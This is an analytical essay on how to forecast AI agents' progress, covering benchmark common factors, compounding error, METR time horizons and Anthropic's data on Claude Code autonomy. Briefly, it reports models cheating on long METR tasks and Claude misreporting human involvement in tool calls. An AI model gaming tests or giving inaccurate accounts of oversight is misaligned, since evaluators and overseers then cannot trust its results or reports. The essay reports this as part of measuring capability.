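The main reply to the first-step objection is that the new systems, unlike XCON and Waymo's cars, may share a model even when they do different jobs. An expert system for computer orders and one for medical diagnosis had separate knowledge, but the refund agent, the insurance-approval agent and an agent that writes software may all run on the same model with different instructions and tools. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed hadn't trained their model any further.

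This answers part of Dreyfus's challenge. He asked for a reason to think that more steps of the same kind would lead to the goal, and criticised programs whose methods worked for only one problem. A model that reads medical records and repairs old code without retraining has some ability that isn't specific to either task. This breadth is evidence against the idea that today's agents are simply expert systems with a better interface.

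Breadth of use nevertheless exaggerates breadth of ability in at least two ways.

People still write the instructions, connect the tools, clean up the data and build the tests for each agent, so some of what looks like the model's versatility comes from their work. The developers of the insurance-approval agent, for example, had already worked out how to do its job. A useful measure of progress would be how much preparation each new kind of work requires. Expert systems continued to require a lot. If teams using general models need less and less preparation as the models improve, the models are doing some of the generalising that people used to do.

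Companies also keep the agents that work and abandon the others. Suppose one firm tries agents on 12 kinds of work and another tries them on 50, and each keeps 10. A survey of deployed agents would find 10 at each firm, although the first firm's success rate was 83% and the second's was 20%. Lists of successful uses rarely include the failures, which readers need to judge how general a model is.

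Mitchell raises a deeper doubt about breadth. Neural networks can learn *shortcuts*, statistical patterns that produce correct answers in the training data for the wrong reasons and fail elsewhere. A model trained on an enormous range of text could have an enormous range of shortcuts, and it would look general wherever its training had covered similar cases. Mitchell wrote in 2021, and the range of current models makes a purely shortcut-based explanation harder to believe now. But an agent's success on familiar work can't remove the doubt, which is about unfamiliar work.

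### One number for many tests

Test scores are a more systematic way to study breadth than lists of deployments. AI researchers test models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A model that beats another on a mathematics benchmark usually beats it on coding and science questions too. Statisticians can therefore summarise much of a model's performance with a single number, often called a *common factor*.

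More than a century ago, psychologists found that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a general mental ability called the *g factor*, but others, including Gary Lupyan, dispute that reading. Lupyan told Scientific American that intelligence tests capture a culture's current values and conditions, and noted that schoolchildren now pass calculus courses that almost nobody could have passed a few hundred years ago.

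The best-known common factor for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. It treats each model as having a capability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where e is about 2.718. If the capability equals the difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The score approaches 100% as capability rises above the difficulty and approaches zero as it falls below. A steep slope means that a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score.

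Take a model with a capability of 170 and a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The difference is 20, and multiplying it by the slope gives 2. The expected score is then 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. The same calculation for three imaginary models and three imaginary tasks, all with a slope of 0.1, gives these scores:

| Task | Model at 130 | Model at 150 | Model at 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
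| Easy (difficulty 110) | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Medium (difficulty 150) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Hard (difficulty 190) | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |

A model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty can't be observed directly, so Epoch estimates both by finding the values that best fit a large table of published scores. The resulting index can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they were run on. This is useful because the best models soon score close to 100% on older benchmarks, which researchers then replace with harder ones.

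The table also shows why a successful refund agent is weak evidence about the best models. If refunds are an easy task, models at 150 and 170 handle almost all of them, and a shop would barely notice the difference. On the medium task, the same two models score 50% and 88%. Success on an easy task shows only that a model is above some modest level of capability, not how far above.

The shop's accuracy requirement changes this somewhat. With these numbers, a shop that accepts 88% accuracy could use the weakest model, while one that requires 98% would need the middle one. Deploying an agent under a strict requirement is therefore more informative than deploying it under a loose one, provided the accuracy comes from the model and not from people checking its work.

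### What the common factor leaves out

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch examined the differences between models that remained after accounting for the common factor in their benchmark scores. The strongest remaining pattern separated Anthropic's Claude models from many of their competitors. Models that ranked high on this dimension were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Two models with the same overall capability could therefore differ noticeably in how well they would handle refund requests.

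Companies deploy agents to do agentic tasks, so a forecaster who judged overall capability from deployed agents alone might overrate a model that is better at these tasks than at others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik would probably not find this unevenness strange. She told Scientific American that cognitive abilities can conflict with one another. Young children, for instance, are fast and flexible learners but poor long-term planners.

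The index also depends on which tasks its benchmarks include. Researchers prefer tasks that a computer can score quickly and cheaply, such as mathematics problems with a single answer or code that either passes its tests or fails. Calming an angry customer, or noticing that the returns policy is causing the complaints, is much harder to score. If models improve fastest on work that is easy to score, partly because companies can train them on it automatically, the index will rise faster than the models' general ability to do work.

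A benchmark's name can make a narrow result look general. Mitchell calls such names "wishful mnemonics", a term she borrows from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about programmers giving their code names like "UNDERSTAND". She applies it to benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Machines surpassed the human scores on several of these tests, and headlines announced that computers now read better than people, though the tests covered only limited versions of the skills in their names. Epoch's "capabilities index" could be misread in the same way. Its scale has no natural zero and is fixed by assigning set values to two models. No score on it marks the point at which a model could do most of the cognitive work that people do.

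A common factor also does not prove that models contain a single general ability. Suppose a company trains each new model on more mathematics, code and legal documents than the last, and training in one subject does not help with the other two. Scores in all three would still rise together from one model to the next because the company's budget rose. A statistician would find a strong common factor, even though each model had three separate skills.

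The correlation between existing benchmarks can't show whether a model has one underlying ability or three separate skills, because companies know about those benchmarks and prepare for the kinds of task in them. A task that nobody had trained the model to do would show the difference. The model should do better than its predecessor on that task if there is one underlying ability, but it might not if there are three separate skills. Comparing models of similar size and date would also help, because the growth of training budgets would then explain less of the correlation.

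The common factor still matters somewhat in the forecasting dispute. Deep Blue would have scored very high in chess and zero on other tests, whereas current models improve on many kinds of task at once. The continuum between narrow and general intelligence that Mitchell disputes may not exist in general, but language models' scores behave as though it did across the tasks that researchers test. Her objection is strongest for work outside that range. She made a similar point to Scientific American about exams designed for people, saying that a machine with a good score may not be able to do what a person with the same score could.

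### Agents on small models

The reply to the first-step objection depends on deployed agents running on general models. It would be much weaker if companies moved their agents to small models specialised for single tasks. The number of agents could then grow for years even if the most capable models did not improve, and a refund agent would again resemble XCON, with a language model in place of the rules.

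*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, argues for using small models in much of the work agents do. It points out that most of the calls an agent makes to its model are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting an order number or choosing between five tools. It argues that small models are good enough for much of this work and cost far less to run. It recommends keeping a larger model for the steps that need open-ended reasoning or conversation.

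Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026) go further in *Avoid Overstretching LLMs for Every Enterprise Task*, proposing that small models should only turn messy input, such as an email, into structured data. Databases would hold the knowledge, ordinary programs would apply the rules, and a controller would decide which part runs next. Frontier models would be used only before deployment, to help write the rules and data formats.

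Part of their case is mathematical. In many business tasks, the right answer depends on information that isn't in the request. When a customer reports a broken kettle, for example, whether the shop owes a refund depends on the purchase date. Suppose 70% of customers who send that message are within the returns period. A model that sees only the message, however large, can't do better than approve every refund, which is wrong 30% of the time. Now suppose a small model extracts the order number correctly in 98% of cases, and a program then looks up the date and applies the rule. If the database and the rule are correct, the system is wrong in at most 2% of cases.

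The proof is sound, but it compares a system that can consult a database with a small model that can't. A frontier model with an order-lookup tool would have the purchase date too, and that is how the shop's agent already works. So the result supports giving agents access to records but doesn't show that the agent should use a small model. Singh and colleagues have a second theorem, about tasks that need more computation than a small model can represent, but it assumes that such tasks exist. Their stronger arguments for small models are practical ones about cost, speed and the ease of auditing each component.

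If companies adopted this design widely, counting agents would become a poor way to track general capability. Some frontier progress would still reach cheap agents later, because frontier models would help build the systems and companies can train small models on the outputs of large ones. But Singh and colleagues argue that this training, called *distillation*, loses information and that small models don't inherit the larger model's more complex reasoning. If they are right, a small model that handled refunds as well as the large model it was trained on would provide little evidence of ability beyond that task.

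The available evidence suggests that the move away from large general models hadn't gone far where researchers looked. Singh and colleagues present their design as a reversal of current practice, in which a single large model often handles several specialised tasks and directs tools and memory. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used proprietary frontier models, and nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues documented ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

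Those interviews date from 2025, though, and the products are well known and general-purpose, where small specialised models are least likely to appear. A brand name doesn't indicate a model's size, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their largest ones. An agent may also send difficult requests to a large model and the rest to a small one. To measure the shift, researchers would need to know which model handled each request, and companies seldom publish that.

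## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent usually needs several steps to finish a job, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. The shop's refund agent needs perhaps five steps, while an agent that ran the shop's warehouse for a week would need thousands. Simple arithmetic explains why an agent that is good at every step can still be very unreliable over the whole job, and why checking its work helps so much. Real agents follow this arithmetic only roughly, and researchers disagree about where it stops applying.

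### Compounding error

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of errors at other steps, and that a single error ruins the job. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is

chance of success = p^n

| Chance of getting a step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
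| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 90% of ten-step jobs but only about 37% of hundred-step jobs.

Suppose a person checks every step of the 95% agent's work and catches and repairs 90% of its errors. The rate of uncorrected errors then falls from 5% to 0.5% of steps. The chance of completing ten steps successfully rises from 60% to about 95% (0.995^10), and the chance of completing a hundred rises from almost zero to 61%. In general, a check that catches 90% of errors lets the same agent take about ten times as many steps at the same success rate. A tired reviewer who catches only half of the errors raises the ten-step success rate to just 78%.

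A single check at the end could do about as well for a ten-step job, if the reviewer can spot the error in the finished result and fix it. But a refund may have gone out by then, so it makes sense to put the check before any step the company can't reverse.

The calculation also shows that a deployed agent's success rate is weak evidence of how often its model errs. A company that reports 95% success on ten-step jobs may have a model that errs at one step in 200 and no reviewer, or a model that errs at one step in 20 and a reviewer who corrects most of its errors.

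### METR's time horizon

Steps vary too much in size to measure a task's length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead uses the time a person needs to complete the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) The specialists know little about the project beforehand, so a task that METR counts as two hours long might take much less time for an employee who knows the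 code. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR didn't have usable human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each AI model then attempts every task about six times, and software scores the results. For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where P is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side equals zero, and the 80% horizon is the value at which it equals ln 4, or about 1.39. If a is 4.8 and b is 0.6, for example, the 50% horizon is 2^8 = 256 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 52 minutes. Both figures come from one curve, so the 80% horizon depends partly on the curve's assumed shape.

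In a January note, METR (2026) warned that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently, since agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems also does not demonstrate a thousand-hour horizon, because anyone could split that work among many people.

A 50% horizon describes average performance across tasks of a given length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found the same pattern across models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent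 draws from METR's curve.

If failures cluster in particular tasks, a company designing a bounded workflow can find the tasks its agent always gets right and give it only those. The agent might then be right nearly every time, even though the same model fails half of the two-hour tasks in METR's collection.

### Competing doubling times

In METR's results, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of about four minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) about three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and to better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

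The speed of that growth depends on where the measurement starts. METR (2026) gave three doubling times when it introduced its current task collection in January. The last two columns below are calculated from those doubling times, starting from Claude Opus 4.6 and counting a working month as 160 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | Early 2028 |
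| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | Around the start of 2027 |

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. METR's older collection of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024, so the 89-day figure seems a poor basis for a forecast on its own. The 131-day figure has the advantage of covering more models. A later fit to METR's data since 2023 gives 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's page that takes its values from METR's data file.

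Equal proportional increases in time horizon on METR's chart may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on unseen tasks. Tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, but the next tenfold increase, to five hours, required a much larger one.

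METR marks all time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because it needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to locate the model's horizon, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Specialists had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the others. By February, METR (2026) was describing even the expanded collection as nearly saturated.

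*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein saying that the measurement was extremely noisy. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Cheating has also made performance on long tasks harder to measure. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust.

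### Readings from autumn 2026

As of early October 2026, METR had not updated its chart since adding a model on May 8. Two more recent sources offer indirect evidence, but they support different conclusions.

In a November 5 review of Anthropic's internal data, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR cautioned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

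The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examines how OpenAI's own staff use its models. He finds that the length of real tasks the models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored tests tend to leave out.

Both could be right, because models may be getting better at self-contained tasks faster than ever while improving slowly at work with unclear goals and missing information. However, the record covers only four months at one company, and employees may give a better model harder work, which would hold its success rate down.

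### A half-life for AI agents

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the logic of compounding error to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, counting in minutes of human work. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon is its half-life:

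chance of success = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, 0.8 = 0.5^(t / T₅₀), so t / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, which means the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

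| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 25 seconds |

On this account, a company that needs 99% reliability can give an agent with a nearly five-hour horizon only tasks that take a person about four minutes. If this is right, a forecaster should expect even a fairly capable model to be used for short workflows.

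In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's first estimates for the model were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. From that 50% horizon, Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. METR's newer task collection raised the 80% figure to about 49 minutes, still only about half of what the formula gives. The 80% horizon also falls short of the formula for every recent model that Metavert lists.

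| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, METR | 80% horizon, half-life formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 124 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

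Each row alone is weak evidence. For example, METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 21 to 105 minutes, which includes the formula's prediction of 95 minutes. All six models fell short of the formula's predictions, which is harder to attribute to chance, but they were tested on the same tasks, so any flaws in those tasks could have affected all six results.

### Why agents fail short tasks too often

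One possible explanation is that agents fail mostly near the start. An agent that misreads the instructions may be doomed within minutes, while one that understood them may carry on safely for hours. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a standard tool from survival analysis, the study of how long patients live or machine parts last. He used the curve

chance of success = e^(−(t / s)^k)

where s sets the overall scale and k describes how the risk changes. If k is 1, the risk is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, and if k is above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

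With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon instead of 0.32. For Claude Opus 4.5, that gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, close to METR's newer figure. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result in February 2026 and gave up his assumption of a constant risk. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have a lower k than other models, since the gap between its two horizons is unusually wide.

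The tasks themselves may also be responsible, because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks, the hard ones, and 20 hours on the other half, the easy ones. Within every task, the risk of failure per hour is constant. The combined 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 41 minutes, well short of the 62 minutes that a single half-life of 3 hours 14 minutes would give. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and the long successes come almost entirely from the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

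*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from METR's curves whether the risk of failure stays constant or rises during a task, since either can produce the same curve if tasks differ enough in difficulty. Repeated runs can help distinguish the two. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task if the risk is constant, and more often if it rises.

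Zhao found no clear sign of a falling risk for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older collection, the data pointed to a rising risk. In the newer collection, this result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed completing. An apparent rise could also mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so its positive finding deserves less weight than its warning about the curves.

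Frequent checks will help on any task if agents fail because their errors build up as they work. If they fail because some tasks are too hard for them, checks will mainly help a company decide which tasks to take away from them.

Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the same data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", although much useful work needs that level of reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton thinks that telling the two curves apart at the extreme would take more than 10,000 tasks.

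METR's chart gives both sides only limited support. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success standard doesn't address reliable performance. METR answers that the length of tasks models can complete has grown at similar rates at 50% and 80% success, and it expects the same at higher levels. But the task length at 99% success starts much lower, so even with similar growth, models would still be years away from completing day-long tasks that reliably.

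### Testing reliability directly

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the same tasks repeatedly and under altered conditions, rather than relying on a curve. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, forecast slow change.

Rabanser and colleagues took four qualities from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and measured them in 12 ways:

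- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its actual results.
- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules, such as charging the wrong amount, and how much harm this does.

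They averaged the first three into an overall score and reported safety separately, so that a rare disaster couldn't vanish into an average.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and cancellations. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the other 26. Each agent did every task five times, then again with five rewordings of the instructions, with tools that failed 20% of the time, and with changed data formats.

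Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and almost absent on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had completed in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, which counts against the assumption that one bad step ruins a job, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Newer models judged their own accuracy better and broke fewer rules. Their most common violation was still wrong charges and refunds, which is a direct concern for the refund agent.

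Part of the lag may come from how the group defined consistency. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that fails all five runs scores 1, the same as one that succeeds in all five, while a better model that succeeds in three scores only 0.04. A model that is acquiring many new abilities could therefore look less reliable for a while. However, this doesn't explain why agents are sensitive to rewording, and an agent that gets a refund right three times in five is still of little use to a shop.

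The findings seem to conflict with Nguyen and Fithian's, in which repeated runs mostly agreed. But the tasks are different, and METR's include many that are far too easy or far too hard for a given model, so repeated runs tend to agree on them. An October preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao summarises, uses METR's data for a newer measure: the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. This is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the model's ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant risk of failure would make it four times shorter. Models are therefore more consistent than the half-life account implies, but a good deal less dependable than a single success would suggest.

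### The cost of another nine

Engineers often count reliability in *nines*: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In the 2025 interview in which he put AGI a decade away, Andrej Karpathy argued that each further nine takes about as much work as the one before, so a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time is only the beginning. He drew this lesson from his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla.

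Karpathy's rule is compatible with both short and long timelines, though people often read it as a prediction of slow progress. It fixes the amount of work needed for each extra nine of reliability, but the time depends on how fast that work gets done. Under Ord's half-life formula, each extra nine of required reliability divides the length of task an agent can handle by ten. Recovering that length takes a little over three doublings of the agent's time horizon, which is about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about 14 months if it doubles every 131 days. Going from 90% to 99.99% on a task of fixed length adds three nines, so it would take about six years at the slower rate or about three and a half at the faster one.

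At the time of the interview, Karpathy found coding agents of little use for his own programming, but he later became much more positive about them. This is compatible with his rule. Code is quick to test, so an agent with one or two nines is already useful to a programmer, and one that succeeds half the time needs only two attempts on average. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output. An agent that issues refunds unattended has no reviewer to catch its errors, so it needs the extra nines itself.

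### Whether workflows should lengthen

If errors are the main reason companies keep workflows short, workflows should lengthen steadily as models improve. A company that requires 95% success can allow about ten steps when the agent errs on 0.5% of them, and about a hundred when it errs on 0.05%. METR's 80% horizon rose twelvefold, from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview a year later, although METR changed its tasks in between. A team that limited its agent to ten steps purely because of errors could now allow about 120 steps of the same kind.

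If reliability lags behind capability, as Rabanser and colleagues found, workflows can stay at ten steps even as models learn to do much harder things. An agent might in one run solve a problem that no earlier model could, but someone would still have to check it every few minutes because nobody could tell which runs would go wrong.

We can't yet tell from the published data which of these explanations is right, because there is no comparable later figure for Pan and colleagues' ten-step finding. The most useful follow-up would track the same teams on the same work and record the step limit, the share of steps that reviewers corrected and the model in use. If the limit rose as the correction rate fell, that would mean errors had been keeping the limit low. If corrections became ten times rarer and the limit stayed at ten steps, the team would have to have some other reason for keeping it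 there.

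## Limits set by companies rather than by the models

A company can limit AI agents by giving them little freedom, as the online shop does with its $100 refund cap, or by not using them at all. Either decision could be due to a weak model or a cautious finance department. The best data on how much freedom agents get come from an AI developer's records of its own products, while the data on how many firms use agents come mostly from surveys.

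### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some took place in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company can follow whole sessions. The rest came through its API, the interface customers use to build their own agents on Claude models. Anthropic can see individual *tool calls* in the API data, such as a database lookup, but can't reliably link them into complete jobs.

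Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median length was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The short median turn isn't evidence that anyone was restraining the agent, since renaming a variable might take Claude 45 seconds however much freedom it has. Anthropic therefore concentrates on the longest turns, which reflect the most ambitious uses but make up a tiny share of the work.

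Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both changes to people watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of checking every action beforehand.

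Part of the increase in automatic approval could come from who keeps using the product. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically, and 15 of those 20 stay for 750 sessions, but only 20 of the other 80 do. The share of users who approve automatically would then rise from 20% to 43% (15 of 35) without anyone changing their habits.

Claude also ends many turns itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so some of these stops result from the developer's view of how the model should behave rather than from a customer's rule or a task the model couldn't do.

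### The case for a deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a *deployment overhang*, a gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. Its main argument is that the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose smoothly across model releases. If turns had become longer purely because models improved, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic takes this to mean that other things also contributed, such as users trusting the tool more, users giving it more ambitious tasks, and improvements to the product.

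This is a good argument that capability doesn't explain all of the growth, but a weaker one that it doesn't explain most of it. Users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement could change how they use it only gradually. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day rolling average, which would blur a small jump.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic points out that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and suggests that people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space says the same chart rebounded when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, which looks more like the effect of a better model.

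An influx of new users can change the figure even if nobody works differently. Suppose one in 1,000 turns by experienced users lasts more than 45 minutes, but only one in 10,000 turns by new users does. If all users are experienced, the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users then account for half of all turns, only about one turn in 1,800 lasts that long, so the percentile falls. Anthropic acknowledges that it can measure only the net result of changes in users, tasks, models and the product.

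Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from its own staff. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. (Claude judged which tasks were hard and which sessions succeeded.) But we would expect the same pattern without an overhang. If the agent was succeeding half as often in August, employees had good reason to intervene more then, and less as its work improved.

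Anthropic compares its data with Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. But a time horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long the agent runs. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would do nearly five hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the apparent gap would disappear. Anthropic makes the same distinction and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures. Yet it concludes in the main text that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

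The size of any overhang also depends on how many failures the user will tolerate. The same model's 80% horizon was only about 49 minutes, so a user who wanted it to succeed four times in five had good reason to assign much shorter tasks.

Anthropic also sells the product it studied, and it benefits from the conclusion that customers could let Claude do more. It published the decline along with the rise, but nobody outside the company has the records needed to repeat the analysis. An experiment would be more convincing than another year of usage data. Anthropic could give randomly chosen users a version of Claude Code that stops less often, then have independent reviewers compare its errors with those of the current version. If errors didn't increase, the old stopping points were stricter than necessary.

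### Autonomy as a design choice

Users can change an agent's autonomy without changing the model, as in Feng and colleagues' example of the research agent. Their scale runs from "operator" to "observer", and a programmer can move toward the observer's role in a few seconds by turning on automatic approval in Claude Code.

Many examples in the API data show that autonomy is only loosely related to difficulty. Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 on risk (the harm a mistake could cause) and autonomy (how independently the agent appeared to act). Anthropic then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

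| Action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Alerting staff to urgent emails | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Sending a meeting reminder takes little ability, but agents do it with a lot of freedom, presumably because a mistake would do little harm. Retrieving a medical record may not be much harder, yet the agents that do it get far less freedom. Anthropic selected these as extreme cases, so they don't establish a general rule about risk and autonomy. Anthropic also can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real or simulated, and it suspects many of the riskiest calls in its data came from security tests.

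About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so it treats these figures as upper bounds on human oversight. But a customer might review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

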